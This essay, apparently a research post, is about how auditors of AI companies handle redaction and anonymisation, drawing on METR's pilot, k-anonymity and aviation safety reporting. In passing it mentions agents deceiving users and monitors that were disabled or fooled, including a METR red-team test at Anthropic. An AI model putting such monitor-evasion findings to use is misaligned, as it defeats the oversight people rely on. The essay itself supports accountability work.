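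In its two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR accepted every redaction, at least in part. This could be because Anthropic was restrained or because METR was lenient, and the record doesn't settle which. METR did ask for a summary, correct two labels and argue that part of one passage could be public. These objections show that it read the passages closely, but Anthropic would have given up very little by agreeing to them.

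METR has criticised Anthropic on larger matters. It found the evidence in the February 2026 report inadequate, and in November it partly dissented from the company's view of its own risks. This is some evidence of independence, but if METR wrongly approves a redaction, probably nobody will ever find out. A mistaken judgement that a model is safe is easier to discover, because other researchers can test the model or something may go wrong in public.

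Another reply is that without heavy redaction there may be no report at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions in METR's November assessment but accepts them if Anthropic wouldn't otherwise have allowed the assessment. He also suggests that Congress obtain the full version.

An auditor has good reason to publish a heavily redacted report if the alternative is no report, but it doesn't have to endorse the redactions. According to Brinsa, in November METR recorded Anthropic's reason for redacting, that the details could speed up other developers, but did not endorse it. This is a sensible default when an auditor is unsure or feels under pressure, because readers learn what the company claims and don't mistake the auditor's silence for approval.

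An auditor's judgement would be more convincing if somebody tested it. A member of the company's board could add three unjustified redactions to a list of 20 and see whether the auditor objects to them. The auditor would know that such tests happen but not which redactions had been added. The company could also have a second person check the redactions, choosing someone who has the right expertise and won't need access to the company again.

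The easiest way to test a redaction is to publish the missing passage once it is no longer sensitive. Each redaction would carry a review date, and the company would either restore the text on that date or explain why it still couldn't. SB 53 already requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years for the documents it covers. Auditors would have more reason to be strict if they knew readers would eventually see the text behind the redactions they had approved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and its estimate of the model's effective compute is probably of little use to a rival by now. If Anthropic published it, readers could check the one redacted figure that METR found material.

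## Anonymising companies in a public report

When an auditor anonymises a fact, it leaves out only the name of the company concerned, so readers still learn what happened. Suppose an auditor learns that a company's monitoring missed an AI agent copying files for a week. The auditor can write that this happened at one of the companies it examined, and the others can check their own monitoring for the same fault. If the company redacted the fact instead, readers would see only a marked gap in the report.

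Anonymisation works for facts that would embarrass a company or lose it customers, but not for facts that are dangerous no matter which company they concern. A rival can copy an unpublished training method without knowing who invented it, and an attacker who reads how to get past "one developer's" monitor can try the same technique on every developer. The auditor still has to cut details like these even when the report doesn't name the company.

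### Ways to hide the name

Auditors can choose from several techniques, and often combine them:

- Unnamed companies: the auditor writes "one developer" each time, so readers can't tell whether two statements concern the same company.
- Fixed labels: the same company is "Company A" throughout, so readers can see, for example, that the company with the weakest monitoring also had the most incidents.
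- Counts: "two of the four companies log every agent session".
- Ranges: "the companies monitor between 60% and 96% of agent sessions".
- Pooled findings: the auditor combines the evidence into a conclusion about the whole group.
- Delayed release: the auditor holds a fact back until the company has fixed the fault or replaced the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses several of these. It pools two years of tests, and its stated purpose is to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". One passage compares the safeguards against biological misuse on two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of the second, "Model B". The report presents this roughly 40-fold increase without identifying the developer of either system.

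Averages and ranges can reveal individual companies' figures. Suppose the auditor reports that four companies monitor an average of 83% of their sessions, and three of them have already published their own figures of 84%, 92% and 96%. Anyone can multiply 83 by four and subtract the three known figures to get 60% for the fourth company. Publishing the range of 60% to 96% reveals the lowest figure directly, and lets the company at 96% learn that it came first and advertise it. It is safer to set broad bands before seeing the data. For example, "All four monitor more than half of their sessions" gives readers a minimum for each company without ranking them.

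Delaying publication makes it less harmful for a company to be identified, because the fault is fixed and the news is old by then. Unlike the other techniques, it doesn't make the company harder to identify. Companies keep publishing in the meantime, so a reader may have more clues after a year than on the first day.

### Four companies are a small crowd

The anonymity set of an anonymised statement is the set of companies it could be about, given what a particular reader knows. Its size can vary from reader to reader.

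Picking one company out of four takes two bits of information, since each bit halves the possibilities. If an auditor reports that one of four companies had a serious monitoring failure, an outside reader with no other clues has a one in four chance of guessing which. A participating company that had no such failure can rule itself out, so its chance is one in three. If two companies have made public statements that rule them out, the outside reader's chance rises to one in two. The remaining company that didn't have the failure then knows which one did, because it can also rule itself out.

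Companies have a reason to make such statements, because each of the three without the failure is under suspicion and would like to deny it. Once all three have done so, the fourth company's silence identifies it, just as a client can be identified when an auditor's staff answer "no" about other clients and "no comment" about that one. The contract could bar participants from commenting on anonymised findings, but a company may have published the relevant facts long before the audit.

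Counts have the same weakness. The table shows how likely different readers would think it is, from the count alone, that any particular company has a problem. For participants, it shows the likelihood for each of the other companies.

| Published count | Outside reader | Participant without the problem | Participant with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Two of four | 50% | 67% | 33% |
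| Three of four | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| All four | 100% | Not possible | 100% |

If an auditor reports that three of four companies have a problem, the company without it can infer that all its rivals have it. A company with the problem can likewise infer that none of its rivals share it if the auditor writes "one of four". The auditor can prevent this second inference by writing "at least one", which is also true and leaves open whether the others have the problem too.

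A finding about "all four" companies is not anonymous to anyone who knows which four were assessed. The UK AI Security Institute similarly reported finding universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. That sentence named no system, but anyone who knows the institute had tested a particular model can tell that it found a universal jailbreak in that model.

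#### Why fixed labels are risky

If a report uses the same label for a company throughout, a reader can combine clues to identify it. For example, an auditor reporting on four companies, W, X, Y and Z, might write that Company A released a model in March, which only W and X did. Forty pages later, the auditor writes that Company A makes its own chips, which only X and Y do. Only X fits both clues, so the reader can tell that every other statement about Company A is also about X, including statements that contain no clues.

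If an auditor refers to every company as "one developer", readers can't combine clues to identify a company, because the clues might concern different ones. But readers also can't connect related findings. A company with weak monitoring is in more danger if its agents often break rules, and without labels such as "Company A", readers can't tell whether the same company has both problems. As a compromise, the auditor can use labels only in passages that need them and assign new ones in each passage.

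The new labels are useless if the auditor always lists the companies in the same order. If four companies appear in alphabetical order in every table, a reader can track each one by its position, even if every row is headed "a developer". The auditor should shuffle the rows separately for each table.

### What the study of medical records adds

Hospitals and statistics offices faced this problem long before AI auditors did. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes how a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, believing the data were anonymous. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and compared it with the medical records. Six people on the list had the same birth date as the state's governor, William Weld, counting Weld himself. Three of the six were men, and of those only Weld lived in his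 postal district. Picking one person out of 135,000 takes about 17 bits of information, and Weld's birth date, sex and postcode provided enough to find his records.

Sweeney's remedy was a rule called k-anonymity. The publisher first identifies the details that outsiders could look up elsewhere, known as quasi-identifiers. The data are k-anonymous if each combination of those details in the data appears at least k times. An outsider who matches the data against a voter list then finds at least k candidates. A hospital can raise k by making details vaguer, for example by replacing birth dates with birth years. An auditor with four clients cannot raise k above four, however vague it makes the details.

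The rule depends on knowing what outsiders can look up. Sweeney acknowledges that the publisher "cannot always know what each recipient of the data knows", and suggests policies and contracts as further protection. For an AI company, the quasi-identifiers might include a launch date, the size of a team, the kind of chips it uses, or a word that only it uses for its monitoring system. Rivals and former employees will recognise details that an auditor thinks are harmless.

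#### When everyone in the group has the same secret

Data that satisfy the rule can still reveal sensitive information. One of Sweeney's example tables is 2-anonymous and includes two women of the same race, birth year and area, both with high blood pressure. Anyone who knows that a particular woman is one of the two learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. *A-COMPASS* (2026) calls this a homogeneity attack. *Disclosure Risk from Homogeneity Attack in Differentially Private Frequency Distribution* (2021) illustrates the same danger with 12 medical records that are 4-anonymous. Similarly, an audit finding about "all four companies" has a k of four but protects none of them, because anyone who knows which companies were audited knows that it applies to each one.

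Researchers responded with a stricter rule, l-diversity, which requires each group to contain several different values of the sensitive fact. A hospital can often meet this rule by merging groups, but an auditor can't if all four companies have the problem, because there is no unaffected company to add. The auditor should therefore treat a non-public fact about all four companies as if the report named them, and get each company's permission to publish it.

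The other attack that *A-COMPASS* describes uses background knowledge to rule out some possible values. Readers of an audit report can do the same if public statements rule out two of the four companies it could be describing.

#### When two publications overlap

Sweeney also shows that two releases that are each safe alone can expose people when combined. In the example, two versions of one medical table are both 2-anonymous but blur different details. Matching the rows by medical problem restores enough detail to isolate individual patients. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) treats this as a general weakness of anonymised data and calls for methods that stay secure when an attacker combines a release with other releases or any outside knowledge.

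Sweeney gives the example of the US defence and energy departments declassifying different parts of the same joint document, which lets a reader combine the two releases and recover the original. An AI company and its auditor can make the same mistake. The company may publish an incident under its own name but leave out the date, while the auditor's anonymised report includes it.

To make it harder for readers to identify companies by comparing reports, an auditor should base each new release on the previous one and never make a detail more specific. It could keep a list of every anonymised statement it has published and check new drafts against it. Changes in which companies are covered can also help readers identify a company. If none of four companies had a certain problem in spring, and one of five has it in autumn, readers will suspect the newcomer.

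Many statisticians now prefer differential privacy, which adds random noise to published numbers so that no single record changes the result much. This works well for thousands of patients, but the noise distorts the results too much when there are only four companies. At a common setting (a privacy parameter of 1), it would change a rounded count of one, two or three about 61% of the time, and an auditor can't publish "two of four" when the true count is one.

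### METR's 2026 pilot

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is the main case of an auditor reporting publicly on several AI companies at once. METR announced in late 2025 that it would assess each company as a whole, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, the pilot produced a private report for each company and one public report of more than 300 pages covering them all.

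Under the pilot's terms, as backlist records them, a company could keep a non-public fact from its own files out of the public report, but it couldn't rewrite METR's conclusions. The private reports gave each company the detail about itself that a pooled public report leaves out. Each participant therefore knew a good deal about its own results, so it would start with a one-in-three chance of guessing which company an anonymous finding about another participant described.

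Because METR named the four participants, readers could narrow any anonymised finding to those companies. Keeping the names secret, as METR does when it tests unreleased models, would have made individual findings harder to trace, but it would also have made the report much less useful to readers.

METR's progress report for March to June 2026 summarises the findings, mostly pooled across companies. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but were "of variable quality" and could be disabled or fooled. The summary doesn't identify the weaker systems. It presents incidents that companies had reported privately to METR alongside incidents from public documents and cheating in METR's own tests, without attributing the private ones to particular companies.

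Other findings apply to every participant. METR wrote that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing them down in their chain of thought. This describes the architecture of the best models at four named companies. The companies had less reason to mind, though, because the finding is reassuring in that it means monitors can read the reasoning.

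The progress report names one company in connection with a weakness. A METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. But because Anthropic allowed this deeper test, a reader of the summary learns of a specific weakness there and of none at the other three companies, whose monitors may have been better or worse.

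An auditor that names companies only when they volunteer for more scrutiny gives them a reason not to volunteer. METR partly corrected this imbalance in October, when it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring that had also found new vulnerabilities. But later publications like this one can undo earlier anonymity. If an auditor describes an unnamed company's monitoring flaw in May and publishes a matching flaw under the company's name in October, readers can work out which company the May report described.

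Company approval can't prevent this kind of exposure. A company can check whether its own facts seem safe to publish, but it doesn't know which facts the other three have approved or what they will all reveal in combination. Showing every company the whole draft would help, but it would also give each one an early look at its rivals' results. Only the auditor knows every company's answers, so it has to check the combinations itself.

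### Aviation, California and the Frontier Model Forum

In 1974, an airline crew in the United States misunderstood an ambiguous instruction from air traffic control, descended too soon and hit a mountain. Investigators found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the other airlines never heard about it. According to Connell, in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, the accident helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of near misses and other hazards.

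Pilots, controllers and mechanics send aviation safety reports to the space agency NASA because they might not confide in the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Each report has a strip that identifies the sender, and NASA's analysts may call the sender with questions. They then stamp the strip and return it as a receipt, and NASA keeps no copy. The analysts remove or generalise names, dates and times, and according to NASA (2021) they also de-identify companies.

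Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA won't seek the reports or use them to punish anyone. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it within 10 days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA finds out some other way, provided the pilot has had a clean record for the previous five years. Reports about accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

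An AI auditor could copy much of this. After checking a fact and asking its follow-up questions, it could destroy the list that links labels to companies, so that a later break-in wouldn't reveal the names. It would have to keep the list if it planned to name the companies eventually.

Anonymity hides an AI company less well than it hides an aircrew, because the pool of candidates is much smaller. The aviation reporting system was receiving about 38,000 reports a year when Connell wrote, so a near miss at an unnamed airport on an unnamed date could have involved any of a great many crews. An unnamed AI company in METR's pilot is one of four. The aviation system also mainly protects individuals from punishment and offers them something in return for reporting, whereas a company that lets an auditor publish an anonymised failure gets no immunity.

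The aviation system also doesn't hold anybody to account. Connell explains that it doesn't monitor or demand corrective action, since people might stop reporting if it seemed to take sides. Accountability comes through other channels. The FAA can still act on violations it learns about elsewhere, and airlines and pilots must still file any reports that other rules require.

California is about to try a similar division for AI. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't obtain those reports through a records request. Each year the office must publish "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it reviews, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first report.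 CalMatters (2025) notes that readers won't learn which models pose a threat. State officials will know, so they will learn more than the FAA does from an ordinary report to NASA. If the state reviews only two or three incidents in a year and one of them has been in the news, the public may also be able to identify that one.

AI companies also share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) cites aviation as a field to learn from, but doesn't describe any way to hide which member supplied a piece of information. Even if the source were hidden, a member reading about another company's flaw would have at least a one-in-five chance of guessing which company it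 was, because the forum has only six members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI).

The Forum relies on limits on use instead. A member may use what it learns only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and planning for incidents. Sweeney recommended this sort of contractual protection for cases where a publisher can't know what each reader knows. It can work among six companies that have signed an agreement, and members have shared collections of jailbreaks under it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. An auditor can't protect a public report this way because the public hasn't signed an agreement.

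### The cost to accountability

Readers who don't know which company had a failure can't do much about it. A customer can't switch to a safer product, an investor can't question the board, and a legislator doesn't know whom to call as a witness. The company may still fix the fault, but nobody outside can check whether it has.

Anonymity also hides weak performers among stronger ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributed the difference mainly to how much effort and money companies had put into their defences. Because the report doesn't name the systems in that comparison, companies that invested little aren't singled out, and those that invested more get no credit and share the suspicion.

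In this example, the public also has an interest in leaving out the names, because a published list of the easiest systems to jailbreak would show people who want help with a weapon which ones to use. To limit this kind of risk, software security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw and then publish the details under the company's name. An auditor could do the same with many safety failures, and publish an anonymised version in the meantime.

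The main argument for anonymity is that companies may otherwise disclose nothing. A company in METR's pilot could refuse to release a piece of evidence, and would presumably refuse less often if its name weren't attached. The 1974 crash shows the danger of not sharing information, since the second crew might have lived if anyone had told their airline about the first crew's mistake, with or without names.

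The strength of this argument depends on what readers need the information for. METR wanted to know whether the industry as a whole posed a significant risk of losing control of its AI systems. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether agents deceive their users inside leading companies, and much less which company it happened at. But pooled findings are nearly useless to a reader deciding whether to trust one company's monitoring.

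The argument also assumes that the company would have refused to be named, and an auditor who offers anonymity from the start won't find out whether that is true. Companies sometimes publish awkward facts about themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, disclosed that they had accidentally exposed chains of thought to their reward code. The auditor should first ask to name the company in the report, and offer anonymity only if the company refuses.

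Even then, anonymity needn't be total or permanent. The auditor can give the names to a regulator in confidence, as happens with incidents under California's SB 53, or agree on a date after which it may name the company. The contract can also exclude the worst cases from anonymity, as the aviation rules do with accidents. It might keep the company anonymous for a near miss inside its own network, but not for an agent's attack on an outside organisation.

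### Testing a sentence before publication

An auditor can test each anonymised sentence by trying to identify the company as a well-informed rival would. For example, a report on four companies might include this sentence: "One developer's monitor stopped checking its coding agents for nine days in March after a software update."

1. List the companies it could concern for an outside reader who has read everything public. All four have coding agents, so the list starts at four. If one company has published figures showing that its monitoring ran without a break all spring, three are left.

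2. Repeat this for each participant that didn't have the failure. It can cross itself off, which leaves two. If two such participants compare notes, they have the answer.

3. Search for every detail separately: the nine days, the month, the software update and the type of agent. Look in the companies' own reports, the press and posts by current and former staff. If a company has already mentioned trouble with a monitoring update in March, the list is down to one.

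4. Read the sentence alongside every other statement that might concern the same company, including those in earlier reports and in anything the company is about to publish. Labels, the order of rows and odd turns of phrase all count as clues.

5. Check what the sentence reveals about the other companies. If it is true of all of them, it needs permission from all of them.

6. Ask whether readers could act on the fact without the name. If they couldn't, go back to the company and ask again to publish the name, either now or on an agreed date.

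Someone who doesn't know which company the sentence describes should carry out the first four steps, because the auditor who wrote it will find it hard to judge how obvious the clues are. The auditor and the companies should agree beforehand on the smallest acceptable list of possible companies, such as two for the best-informed rival acting alone.

The invented sentence fails the test if a company has mentioned the March update. The auditor could change it to "In the first half of 2026, at least one developer's monitoring of its agents failed for more than a week." This keeps the fact that matters most for safety and drops the month, the exact length, the cause and the type of agent. The auditor then runs the test again. If a rival could still identify the company, the auditor should treat the sentence as if it named the company and publish it only with that company's permission.
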